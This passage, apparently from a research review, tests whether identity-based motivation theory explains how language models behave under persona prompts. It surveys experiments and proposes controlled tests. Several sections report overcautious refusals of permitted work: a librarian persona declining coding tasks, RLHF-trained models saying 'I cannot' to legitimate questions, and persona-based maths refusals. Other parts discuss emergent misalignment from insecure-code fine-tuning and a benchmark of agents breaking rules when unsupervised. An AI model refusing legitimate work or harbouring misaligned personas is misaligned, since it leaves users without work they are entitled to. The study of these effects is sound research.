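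Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, give a reason to expect only part of what the theory predicts. They divide behaviour into what is stable about a person, the identity that a situation brings out, and the situation itself. A persona prompt supplies the stable part and the conversation supplies the situation, but the model has to infer the identity from those two alone. Two simulated people with the same profile will therefore behave alike in the same situation, apart from chance. Two real librarians with the same profile would differ because they have different memories, and Oyserman thinks people build identities partly from memory. A one-sentence cue supplies no memories, so the meaning of "librarian" may change with the setting, but it will still reflect the model's idea of a typical librarian.

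Actions could feed back into identity in a language model in two ways. Within a conversation, the model computes each new word from all the text so far, including its own replies. If its character has given up on two problems, the text now portrays someone who gives up, which could make the character more likely to give up again. This influence disappears when a new conversation starts. Training can make a lasting change because it alters the model itself.

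Researchers can test the loop between identity and action by writing a model's earlier replies themselves, which psychologists cannot do with people. They can have the model's character persist in half the conversations and give up in the other half, then compare what it does next. Because models tend to continue any pattern in a text, researchers would also need a control in which another speaker gives up in the same way. If that affects the model just as much, the result has little to do with identity.

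### A character that the model plays

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay on a blog of the AI company Anthropic, gives the account that best supports comparing language models with people. When a model learns to predict what a character in a novel or a person on a forum will write next, it helps to represent what that person believes and wants. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author who has to understand the characters. Later training on conversations between a user and an "Assistant" narrows down which character the Assistant is. They recommend predicting what such a system will do by asking what the Assistant would do.

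For a model that plays a person, an identity cue is further evidence about who is speaking. The theory would apply to the model indirectly, through the text it learned from. If people give up on hard tasks that feel identity-incongruent, and novels and forums record this, a model that plays a person well should give up too. The effect could even be larger in models than in people, because models learn from what people write, and writers may make identity seem more powerful than Oyserman's experiments suggest it is.

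Marks and colleagues describe training as updating probabilities over a range of possible characters. Each training example makes the characters who would have responded that way more likely and the others less likely. What the model reads during a conversation shifts the probabilities again. This is enough to produce a loop, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the character is persistent and a 20 per cent chance that it is easily discouraged. A persistent character gives up on 10 per cent of hard problems and a discouraged one on 60 per cent. The chance that the character is persistent and gives up on a given problem is therefore 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the chance that it is easily discouraged and gives up is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If the character gives up once, the chance that it is easily discouraged rises from 20 to 60 per cent, and the chance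 that it gives up on the next hard problem rises from 20 to 40 per cent. If it gives up again, these chances rise to 90 and 55 per cent.

This calculation involves no motivation, yet it produces a downward spiral much like that of the girl who misses one maths lesson and then another. Unlike Oyserman's loop, this spiral can never push the rate of giving up above 60 per cent, because the model is choosing between characters it already has.

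The best evidence for this account comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further on a narrow set of examples. When researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, it also began to express wishes to harm people, which had nothing to do with the code. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is probably malicious, so the training made a malicious character more likely. The broad change does not appear if the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, because complying with a request doesn't suggest malice. Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found patterns inside a model that correspond to such characters, and restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples.

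This resembles Oyserman's claim that people partly infer who they are from what they do. In both cases, what an action implies about a person depends on why they did it. Marks and colleagues use the analogy of a child who learns to be a bully if praised for bullying, but learns to act if praised for playing a bully in the school play.

The theory's predictions about effort are less certain. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely the Assistant character explains what these systems do. Developers also train models by rewarding solved problems, which could teach a model to keep working whatever character it is playing. A cue would then change how the librarian talks about a hard problem but not how long she works on it. Marks and colleagues expect that much heavier training of this kind could make models less like characters, although they did not notice this in 2025, when such training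 grew a good deal.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) contrasts the persona selection model with an older account in which a model can play almost anyone and each character is temporary role-play. On the older account, "You are a librarian" assigns a part. If the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues is right, training has already made a helpful assistant the default, and the librarian must compete with it. This fits dynamic construction quite well, since a person also has several identities that may be relevant at once. Whether Linnea writes the code would depend on whether the librarian or the assistant identity is more salient.

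### An imitation of what people write

A sceptic can accept that models take on roles but deny that motivation is involved. Much of a model's training text about librarians was written by people who are not librarians, and it mentions card catalogues and quiet voices more often than programming, although plenty of librarians can program. A model that refuses to code as a librarian may be repeating this stereotype. On this view, the word "librarian" leads to the refusal without any goal or interpretation of difficulty in between.

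Work on bias offers some support for this. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) cites several studies in which assigning a persona changed how well models reasoned and sometimes amplified social biases. If a model does worse at maths when told that it belongs to a group stereotyped as bad at maths, the theory seems unnecessary to explain the result.

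Models without personas also seem to lack at least one human kind of motivation. In four studies of political opinion, people reasoned towards conclusions they already favoured. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated the studies with ten models from five families, which did not appear to do the same. This suggests that any motivation a persona displays is part of the performance. It is weak evidence against the theory, though, because the main test left out identity cues, and wanting a particular conclusion is different from putting effort into a task.

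Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) present the best evidence on the other side in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They asked five models, all of them old by 2026, to rate their motivation to do various tasks from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, the same models chose between two tasks and tended to pick the one they had rated higher. The researchers conclude that models "behave as if" they have motivation. But people write more eagerly about coding than about counting to a billion, so a model could produce both the ratings and the choices by imitation.

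Nahum and colleagues also found that models put less effort into a task after reading that it was probably too difficult for them. This looks like difficulty-as-impossibility, but the models may have been following instructions, because the same message told them that there was "no point in trying hard".

Imitation could also reproduce some of Oyserman's own findings, because in her theory congruence depends on what people believe about their group, and those beliefs can include stereotypes. But in the health studies, minority students had their own beliefs about which habits were White, whereas the beliefs a model reproduces about the same group may come mostly from outsiders. Researchers could test this by choosing a profession that insiders and outsiders describe differently, asking both groups how a member would react to a hard task, and checking which answer a model's behaviour matches.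 If it matches the outsiders' answer, the model is a poor guide to how identity affects people, even if it plays a consistent character.

### An instruction in other words

"You are a librarian" may be only a short way of saying "Answer in the style of a librarian". Developers train models to follow instructions, so this explanation needs no new mechanism. Many persona prompts also contain explicit instructions. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) includes a typical template, which assigns a role and then adds four numbered instructions, including one to stay in character and never admit to being an AI. If a model changes its behaviour after such a prompt, we can't tell whether the role or the instructions caused the change.

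A biography meant as an identity cue can accidentally include an instruction. Besides Linnea's, Salomon and colleagues wrote a biography of Ron, an engineer who dislikes unnecessary code. One sentence says that his code is usually shorter than his teammates'. Models playing Ron wrote less, but they may have been obeying that sentence. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing the sentence and the rest of the biography separately.

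On the instruction view, a cue should mostly change style. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) offers a useful way to check this by comparing each answer with one given to the same task without a persona. It separately measures changes that a role may reasonably cause and errors that it should not. The first group covers the knowledge a model draws on, how it sounds and how it carries out the task. The second covers inventing facts and ignoring explicit requirements. If cues affect only the first group, calling them style instructions is probably enough.

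Linnea is harder to explain, because refusing to write code is more than a matter of style and her biography contains no instruction to refuse. Salomon and colleagues interpret a persona as a soft instruction that can compete with a model's usual tendency to help, but say that heavier training in role-play would explain the refusals equally well. A defender of the instruction view can always reply that the refusal was implied, but if any behaviour can count as an implied instruction, no result could show that the view is wrong. The view becomes testable if it is taken to predict that a plain instruction, with no character attached, would have the same effect as the cue.

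### What could stand in for felt difficulty

The theory's prediction about hard tasks depends on the feeling of difficulty, and nobody knows whether a language model has anything like that feeling. Researchers could instead look for something that increases when a task is hard and could affect what the model does next.

A model's uncertainty might be a counterpart to the difficulty a person feels. Researchers can measure it from the probabilities the model gives to its next words, or by asking the same question 20 times and counting how many answers agree. If 18 agree, the question is probably easy for the model, and if only 6 agree, it is probably hard. But a model can be consistently wrong, and its uncertainty might not affect whether it carries on, even if researchers can measure it.

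Failed attempts are a more promising source of difficulty, because an error message becomes part of the text the model uses to compute its next step. Researchers can also introduce failures at random. But failures also provide information about the chance of success, so a model that stops after three errors may be doing what expectancy-value theory predicts, without interpreting the difficulty.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they tend to write more when a problem is hard. The length of this reasoning could therefore measure difficulty, but it is also the obvious measure of effort. Nahum and colleagues use the length of answers to measure effort and call it a coarse measure. A researcher who used length to measure both could not tell whether a model wrote more because the task was harder or because it put in more effort.

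Some models also write as if they were upset. Marks and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning tended to be worse when it did. They think the likely cause is that the model predicts how a human in that position would sound, though this case looks the most like a feeling that affects behaviour. The panic might also have resulted from mistakes rather than caused them.

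The river-listing test suggested for people could show whether difficulty also carries over between tasks in a model, as Oyserman says it does in people. The model would list either 5 or 60 rivers, which gives no information about its mathematical ability, and then get a maths problem it can solve. If the long list made it more likely to give up on the problem, something in the model would be acting like a feeling of difficulty. If only earlier failures at maths had this effect, information about the odds of success would be enough to explain it. The long list also puts more text before the problem, so the test would need a third condition in which the model reads a finished list of 60 rivers instead of writing one.

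### A test that separates the views

For the main test, researchers could use solvable maths problems and a program that checks each answer. The model gets up to ten attempts at each problem, and it has given up if it stops before using all ten without a correct answer. Wrong answers should not count as giving up, because a model may lack the ability to solve a problem, whatever character it is playing.

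The researchers would first run the model with no cue and sort the problems into easy and hard by how often it solves them. They would need problems that the model often fails. The two models that Salomon and colleagues tested passed more than 90 per cent of the checks on their code even without a persona. Salomon and colleagues could not make the tasks harder without making them artificial, so their study provides little evidence about the effect of difficulty.

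Both cues would describe a woman with good marks in maths. In the congruent cue she would see maths as part of who she is, and in the incongruent cue as something other people do. Her marks have to be the same in both because a cue that suggests low ability could make a model give up for that reason alone.

One necessary control is to word each cue in many different ways. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) similarly compared 162 personas with 30 rewordings of "a helpful assistant" to see how much wording alone changes a model's answers. If the answers differ as much across ten wordings of the same identity as they do between the two identities, there is no reason to attribute the difference to identity.

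Another control replaces the character with a plain instruction, such as "Treat maths as outside your field and do not spend long on it." This would probably make a model give up more often on hard problems but have little effect on easy ones, which are quick to solve anyway. An instruction can therefore also have an effect that depends on difficulty. A larger effect of identity cues on hard tasks would be evidence that they change more than style, but a comparison with the plain instruction is needed to show that identity does more than an instruction would.

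The last control varies the job title and the biography separately. For example, a prompt might describe a librarian who has loved number theory since school, or a mathematician who has come to feel that the subject is for other people. A model that plays a coherent character should follow the biography, while one that repeats stereotypes should follow the title. The table gives the likely results on hard problems, though supporters of each view might separate the two sets of predictions differently.

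| Change, on hard problems | Model plays a character | Model imitates stereotypes | Cue is an instruction about style |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maths feels like "me" or like something for others; same title and marks** | Large difference in giving up | Small difference | Difference in tone only |
| **Title changes from mathematician to librarian; same biography** | Small difference | Large difference | Difference in tone only |
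| **Plain instruction replaces the character** | Same effect on maths, but less effect on tasks the instruction does not mention | Effect no longer depends on the group | Same effect as the cue |
| **Earlier replies show the character giving up** | More giving up, also on other tasks that a discouraged person would avoid | More giving up on tasks the group supposedly avoids | Little change |

These results would still not show that a model interprets difficulty as the theory predicts, since a character might give up on maths because she dislikes it. Asking a student what her struggle means may change how she goes on. Researchers can avoid this with a model by copying the conversation just after the first failed attempt, asking one copy how important the problem is and how likely it is to succeed, and letting the other continue undisturbed. If Oyserman's account carries over, failure should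 make the problem more important to a character who sees maths as hers, and that increase should predict how long the other copy persists. If the character only lowers her estimate of success, expectancy-value theory fits better.

### How many runs the test needs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that switching from the congruent to the incongruent cue raises the share of runs in which the model gives up from 5 to 6 per cent on easy problems and from 30 to 45 per cent on hard ones. The increase is 1 percentage point on easy problems and 15 on hard ones, so the interaction is 14 points.

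Each combination of cue and difficulty is a cell, so there are four cells. The number of runs per cell depends on how much chance affects each rate. A rate p contributes p × (1 − p), which gives

0.0475 + 0.0564 + 0.2100 + 0.2475 = 0.5614

For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the interaction (80 per cent power) at the usual significance level of 0.05, the number of runs per cell is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5614 ÷ 0.14² ≈ 225

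The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the desired power. The four cells need about 900 runs in total. Halving the interaction to 7 points would roughly quadruple that number.

Comparing the character with a plain instruction requires more runs. If the instruction produced an interaction of 7 points, with giving up rising from 30 to 38 per cent on hard problems, researchers would have to detect a 7-point difference between two interactions, which would take about 1,800 runs in each of eight cells. A test with 225 runs per cell could easily find a significant interaction for the character but not for the instruction, even though the two interactions did not differ significantly from each other.

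The figure of 225 holds only if runs are independent, and 15 runs on the same problem are not independent evidence about hard problems in general. If each cell has 15 problems with 15 runs each, and the cue's effect varies between hard problems with a standard deviation of 15 points, the chance of detecting the interaction falls from 80 to about 60 per cent. Using 225 different problems once each brings it almost back to 80. The same issue affected the librarian study, which used 12 tasks. When Salomon and colleagues allowed for the similarity of runs on the same task, the effect of personas on correctness no longer differed significantly between the two models.

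Researchers would also have to decide in advance whether to measure the interaction in percentage points or in odds. In the invented numbers, the incongruent cue multiplies the odds of giving up on hard problems by about 1.9, which is a rise of 15 percentage points. If it also multiplied the odds by 1.9 on easy problems, giving up there would rise by only 4 points, from 5 to about 9 per cent, because a model that almost never gives up has little room to change. The interaction would then be 11 points even though the cue had the same proportional effect on both kinds of problem. The invented odds on easy problems rise by a factor of only 1.2, so some interaction remains when it is measured in odds, but detecting it would take about 1,800 runs per cell instead of 225.

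## What experiments with personas and identity cues have found

Researchers have run many experiments with personas, though seldom with Oyserman's theory in mind, and the results cover some of the theory's four predictions better than others. An identity cue can change behaviour not mentioned in the prompt, and training a model on a character's reactions can change how it behaves in other situations. Evidence is mixed on whether a persona means different things in different settings. Nobody appears to have published a proper test of the central prediction, that identity matters most when a task is hard. When a cue does have an effect, the model may be playing a character, repeating a stereotype or following an implied instruction about style, and different experiments support different explanations.

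### A librarian asked to write code

Salomon and colleagues tested their research librarian persona, Linnea, on Claude Opus 4.8 from Anthropic and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, each developer's flagship at the time. Each model did 12 programming tasks five times without a persona, five times as Linnea, and five times as each of two software engineers. Maya likes carefully structured code, and Ron likes short code. This gave 480 answers, 60 for each model in each condition. Each answer's score was the share of automated tests its code passed.

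Opus scored 0.67 on average as Linnea, down from 0.92 without a persona. As Linnea, it included a disclaimer in 55 of the 60 answers, for example that it was a research librarian and not a software developer, and it wrote no code in 12. One of those 12 replies offered three books and a database tutorial instead. GPT-5.5 scored 0.95 as Linnea and 0.97 without a persona, and it never wrote a disclaimer or refused.

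An answer without code scores zero, so the 12 refusals alone would have lowered Opus's average from 0.92 to about 0.74. Its other 48 answers averaged about 0.84, so Opus seems to have written slightly worse code as Linnea even when it agreed to help, though chance may explain some of the gap.

The refusals are evidence against the view that a persona is only an instruction about style. Every task came with an explicit request for a complete code block, so Opus was directly told to write code and at most implicitly told to refuse. The refusals don't show whether Opus was playing a character or repeating a stereotype, because Linnea's title and biography both make her a librarian.

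GPT-5.5 presumably learned the same stereotypes about librarians from its training text but still wrote the code, so learning a stereotype is evidently not enough to make a model act on it. Salomon and colleagues did not test why the two models differed.

The results for the engineer personas fit the style view better. Only Opus acted on an identity, but both models picked up the hint about short code in Ron's biography. When playing Ron, Opus wrote 30 per cent less and GPT-5.5 wrote 25 per cent less.

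Salomon and colleagues call the librarian result exploratory. They had intended Linnea as a control, and they decided how to count disclaimers only after noticing them. Chance is very unlikely to explain 55 disclaimers from one model and none from the other. But with one librarian and two models, the experiment can't show how often other identities would lead a model to refuse, or whether other models would do the same.

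### Personas that could not do the sum

Earlier models sometimes refused to answer for worse reasons. Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, gave 19 personas to four models and tested them on 24 sets of questions. Some personas made the models reason worse. The models either declined to answer, giving the persona as the reason, or answered as usual but got more questions wrong. The researchers tried to prevent this by changing the prompt, with little success.

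Luz de Araujo and Roth quote one of these refusals, in which the model apologised that "as a physically-disabled person, I am unable to perform mathematical calculations". The stereotype view explains this reply best, although it is almost exactly Oyserman's "not for people like me". A physical disability has nothing to do with arithmetic, so a believable disabled character would do the sum. The reply sounds like what a prejudiced outsider might assume about disabled people.

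Luz de Araujo and Roth's 2024 experiments cover 162 personas and seven models. For GPT-3.5, the best and worst personas were 21 percentage points apart in accuracy, averaged over three sets of questions. For GPT-4, the gap was under 5 points. The more capable model was much less sensitive to its persona, but Opus 4.8, which is far more capable than either, can still be sensitive.

Some of their results are what we would expect from a model that plays characters. On a test of general knowledge, personas with a graduate education did better than those with a college education, who did better than those with only a high school education. But a model that repeated stereotypes about education would produce the same order, so this result doesn't favour either view.

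Their results on refusals are harder to explain with either view. Gemma 7B, a small Google model, refused 29 per cent of requests as a "black person" and 3 per cent as an "African-American person". The two labels aren't identical, but a difference in character or stereotype could hardly explain so large a gap. The wording itself seems to have mattered, perhaps because developers had trained the model to respond cautiously to some terms. A researcher who tested only one of these labels could easily have mistaken an effect of wording for an effect of identity.

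The refusals also differed in kind. Sometimes the model wrote that it couldn't do the task, as Linnea did, and sometimes that it couldn't have a given sexuality because it was an AI. In the second case the model rejected the identity, so we can't tell from the refusal how it would behave if it accepted one. Luz de Araujo and Roth counted both kinds together, along with refusals that gave no reason.

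### Expert personas and accuracy

Many people begin a prompt with something like "You are a senior software engineer" in the hope of getting better work. If such a cue motivated a model, it might raise accuracy. Luz de Araujo and Roth checked this by comparing expert personas with other personas on questions in the experts' own subjects. They ranked 162 personas, 30 versions of "a helpful assistant" and a prompt with no persona by average accuracy across seven models.

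| Subject of the questions | Rank with no persona | Average rank of the experts | Rank of the best expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Law** | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| **Computer science** | 22 | 23 | 5 |
| **Psychology** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Health** | 1 | 59 | 4 |

On average, the expert personas beat the prompt with no persona in only one of the four subjects, psychology. At least one expert beat it in three of the four, but every subject except psychology had several experts, and the best of several will often do well by luck. The average is a better guide because a user has to choose an expert before seeing the results. The health experts included a dentist, an orthodontist and a veterinarian, which may be why they did badly on general medical questions. Across all 57 subjects in the test, the prompt with no persona ranked first.

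The 2026 code study also found no gain from personas. Opus scored 0.87 as Maya and 0.90 as Ron, compared with 0.92 without a persona, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 as either engineer, compared with 0.97. The margins of error still allow a benefit of 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations, depending on the model and the engineer, so Salomon and colleagues conclude only that they observed no improvement. They also cite research in which presenting a model as an expert made its answers less accurate.

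These null results fit the style view well, since the engineers' habits changed the length of the code but not its quality. They are also compatible with the character view, because a model can play a lawyer without knowing any more law. They are only weak evidence against Oyserman's theory, which concerns effort. Trying harder would raise a model's score only if it had been failing for lack of effort, and the model rarely failed the programming tasks.

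### Self-reported motivation

Nahum and colleagues measured motivation more directly by asking five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate how motivated they were to do 1,305 tasks. The ratings were similar when the researchers asked again in a new conversation (a correlation of 0.88). On average, the models had rated the tasks they consistently chose 12 points higher, on a scale out of 100, than the ones they passed over. Ratings given before a task had a correlation of 0.33 with the quality of the work, as another language model judged it, and 0.18 with its length.

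The researchers then asked 162 people how motivated a typical person, or a typical AI system, would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' ratings of their own motivation correlated at 0.47 with people's expectations of a typical person and at 0.39 with their expectations of a typical AI system. People expected a typical person to be keen to volunteer at an animal shelter and a typical AI system not to be, and the models rated themselves highly motivated to do it.

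A language model can't walk a dog, so its enthusiasm for the shelter supports the view that models imitate, although a model playing an eager human character would give the same ratings. The study had no identity cue, so it can't show whether identity affects a model's motivation. It does show that a model's statements about its motivation help predict what it will do, which researchers would need to know before using such statements to test the theory.

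Nahum and colleagues also asked the models to rate each task for interest, value, challenge, mastery and fear, and the ratings resemble Oyserman's account of difficulty in one respect. Ratings of challenge were grouped with ratings of interest and value, while mastery and fear formed a separate group. Oyserman also separates value from the odds of success, but her two scales are roughly uncorrelated among Americans, whereas the models' two groups had a correlation of 0.66. People often describe interesting work as challenging, so imitation could explain this pattern too.

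The researchers also put short messages before the tasks, such as a promise of a $1,000 reward or an appeal to a sense of purpose. Messages meant to encourage the models consistently raised their ratings of their own motivation but improved their work only in some cases, which is what one would expect if the messages mostly changed the tone of the replies. Threats of losing money generally had a larger effect than promises of earning it, as they often do with people.

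### Giving up and carrying on

When the models could choose between two tasks, they strongly avoided a task presented with the message that it was too difficult. That message was close to an instruction not to try, but a second message, which described the task as meaningless, reduced effort in much the same way without relying on difficulty, so the models may have been responding to discouragement of any sort. Nahum and colleagues put the same messages before easy and hard tasks and analysed the two kinds of task together, so it is unclear from their results whether the messages had more effect on hard tasks.

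Other research concerns models that claim to be unable to do things they can do. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) uses learned helplessness as a metaphor for this. In learned helplessness, people or animals that could not control something unpleasant stop trying, even when they later could. The paper argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of reply people prefer, penalises models for engaging with sensitive topics until they reply "I cannot" to legitimate questions they are able to answer. The topics are sensitive but not especially hard, and the paper's explanation relies on what developers rewarded, so identity-based motivation theory adds nothing to it.

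The software that runs a model can also make it persist. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) measures how often AI agents break rules when they work without a user present. In one condition, an agent that stops early gets a message that sends it back to work, up to six times. Each message includes a note that it does not come from the user, so that the agent won't mistake it for permission to ignore a rule. An agent that keeps working may just be following instructions. To test whether identity affects giving up, researchers would have to leave these messages out, because otherwise few agents would give up.

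An experiment by Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, comes closest to testing identity and difficulty together. They started from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a core belief about oneself, such as being incapable, shapes how a person reacts to, explains and copes with events. They trained ten open models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on about 340 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each version of a model learned reactions written from one of six beliefs: incapable or capable, worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable.

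The researchers then gave some of the models factual questions with "I don't know" as an extra option. Versions trained on "incapable" reactions were 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely to choose it as versions trained on "capable" ones, counting only questions that both had answered correctly without that option. In another test, the researchers told the models that their answers to maths problems were wrong. The "incapable" versions were then 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to prefer a reply with no further attempt over one with a new attempt.

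This looks much like difficulty-as-impossibility, and it favours the character view. Only 4 of the 343 "incapable" reactions contained the phrase "I don't know", and few of the training situations involved knowing or being tested, so the models could not have learned this behaviour by copying sentences.

Another result from Wu and colleagues fits Oyserman's theory less well. The models' tendency to give up on hard problems depended on whether the trained belief was negative or positive, and hardly on which belief it was. Oyserman would expect a belief that one is incapable to matter more on a maths problem than a belief that one is unlovable. General gloominess in the trained models would explain the result without any link between the task and the identity.

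Wu and colleagues did not test whether the belief mattered more on hard problems than on easy ones. They also measured the probability each model gave to prepared replies, instead of having the models work on the problems. A model that gave "I'll stop here" a higher probability than the other replies might still have kept going if it had been solving a real problem with tools and time.

### The same persona in a new situation

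People behave quite differently from one setting to another. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, analysed 5,001 posts by 1,667 Reddit users, each of whom had written in three different forums. About three-quarters of the variation in the psychological traits expressed in the posts was between posts by the same person, and the rest was between people. Part of the within-person variation is measurement error, because software inferred the traits from short texts, but questionnaire studies have also found a great deal of variation within people.

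They then wrote six profiles based on the posts, including a distressed person who needs reassurance and a driven one who wants results. GPT-4o and two smaller models answered 127 questions as each of these people and with no profile, which gave 2,667 answers. Having a profile changed the answers noticeably, but which profile it was made little difference (p = 0.054). Harry and colleagues call the models "state-blind". This fits the style view, since being told to act as a person seems to have affected the answers much more than who that person was.

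It is not a direct test of dynamic construction, however. Each profile described a different person in a fixed state, whereas the theory predicts that one person will behave differently when the situation changes. The measure was also fairly crude. The researchers scored how similar the answers were in meaning, and two answers to "Should you report a friend who cheated on an exam?" will score as similar because they share a subject, even if one is yes and the other no. The p-value was just above the usual threshold, so the result doesn't show that the profiles had no effect.

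Researchers could instead ask another language model whether each answer suits the character, but a model can have trouble distinguishing similar personalities. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) paired replies with right and wrong personalities and asked models to tell the correct pairings from the incorrect ones. By the strictest measure, GPT-5.4 scored 97 per cent when the wrong personality was the opposite of the right one, but 45 per cent when the two were similar. A model used as a judge could therefore detect that a shy character had become outgoing, but it might well miss the subtler changes of meaning that dynamic construction predicts.

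Harry and Feng came closer to a proper test by putting the same simulated people into several situations. Simulated people with a fixed profile behaved almost the same in every situation, while real people varied much more. The researchers then added a step that selects one of a person's identities, such as parent or employee, based on the situation, and the model acts out that identity. This brought the simulation closer to real people on all five personality traits they measured.

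The improvement was limited. In a published survey about recruiting people for clinical trials, the best advertising theme depended on how much a person trusted the healthcare system. The simulation reproduced the overall effect of trust on ad ratings, but not how the best theme varied with trust. The results suggest that models do not construct identities from a situation as fully as people do, and that developers have to supply part of that process.

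Harry and Feng also cite a study by Han and colleagues, which found that models expressed the same personality prompt differently in four conversational settings. The two findings are compatible, because a model may write more formally in an interview than in a chat whatever its persona.

In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, the trained beliefs were even less sensitive to the situation. A model trained on "incapable" reactions chose "incapable" replies no more often in situations about achievement than in social ones. This result does not fit Beck's theory or Oyserman's postulate that only relevant identities affect judgment. It suggests a character with one dominant trait and little flexibility.

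### Actions that change the character

The belief experiments also bear on the last prediction, that actions change identity. Wu and colleagues gave the trained models a questionnaire about 96 situations, with six replies to each, one per belief. They looked mainly at kinds of question that the training had not covered, such as why an event happened or what the person would do next. Before training, the models chose any given belief about one time in six, as expected by chance. Afterwards they chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not have this effect.

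Wu and colleagues trained the models with a prompt about talking to a counsellor, but the models still favoured the trained belief with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" or with no system prompt. In those cases, the shift was 44 to 88 per cent as large as with the training prompt.

The content of the training determined what kind of character emerged. For comparison, Wu and colleagues used versions of a Llama model that other researchers had trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports. GPT-4o classified between 9 and 17 per cent of these models' answers to general questions as misaligned, meaning roughly harmful or hostile, compared with at most 0.1 per cent for the models trained on beliefs about the self. This favours the character view, because someone who gives reckless financial advice may well be careless of other people in general, while someone who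 feels incapable is no more likely to be malicious.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether reframing the training would reduce the change, as it does when a user asks for insecure code. They presented the same reactions in four ways. The table shows the resulting shift towards the trained belief for each, in percentage points.

| How the training presented the reactions | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
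|---|---|---|---|
| **The model's own replies** | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| **The thoughts of someone called Sam** | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| **Entries in the model's own record of its thoughts** | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| **Examples on a therapy worksheet** | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Reframing reduced the change in all three models but never removed it. Even when the reactions were presented as worksheet examples, which a person could read without learning anything about herself, they kept at least half their original effect. This partly supports the comparison with Oyserman's loop, in which what an action implies about a person depends on why she did it.

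The reactions still had 75 to 81 per cent of their effect when they were Sam's, so only about a fifth to a quarter of the change depended on the model producing them as its own. The models' judgments about other people also shifted about as much as their judgments about themselves. The models seem to have learned mainly that people react this way, and to a lesser extent that they themselves do. Oyserman's claim is about people's own actions, and she would not expect a student who watched Sam give up on algebra to lose most of her own confidence, so imitation explains this part of the results better than Oyserman's claim does.

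Evidence also suggests that the models learned something more general than a set of phrases. Wu and colleagues found a pattern in the models' internal activity that went with each belief. When they added this pattern to a model that had not had this training, its answers shifted towards the belief, at the most effective settings by 30 to 60 per cent as much as training had shifted them. The trained belief still predicted the models' choices after the researchers adjusted for how similar in meaning the replies were to the training text.

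Prompts seem to work differently from training. When Wu and colleagues described the belief in a persona prompt instead of training it in, the same adjustment removed almost all of the effect. This is consistent with the model picking replies that resemble the description it has just read. Prompts changed behaviour in 14 of the 16 combinations of task and model tested, and the two exceptions were both competence tasks with Qwen3 8B. A result from training therefore can't be assumed to hold for a one-sentence identity cue.

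GPT-4o wrote the reactions, and the researchers trained other models on them, so none of the trained models acted first and then drew a conclusion about itself. To test the loop, researchers would have to let a model give up on some problems, train it on its own record of giving up, and see whether it then gave up more often.

The loop within a single conversation is easier to test, but the evidence is just as indirect. Some of Wu and colleagues' prompts contained between 8 and 32 earlier questions and in-character replies, which is close to writing a model's past for it. Each of these prompts also described the character's belief, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the replies would have been enough on their own.
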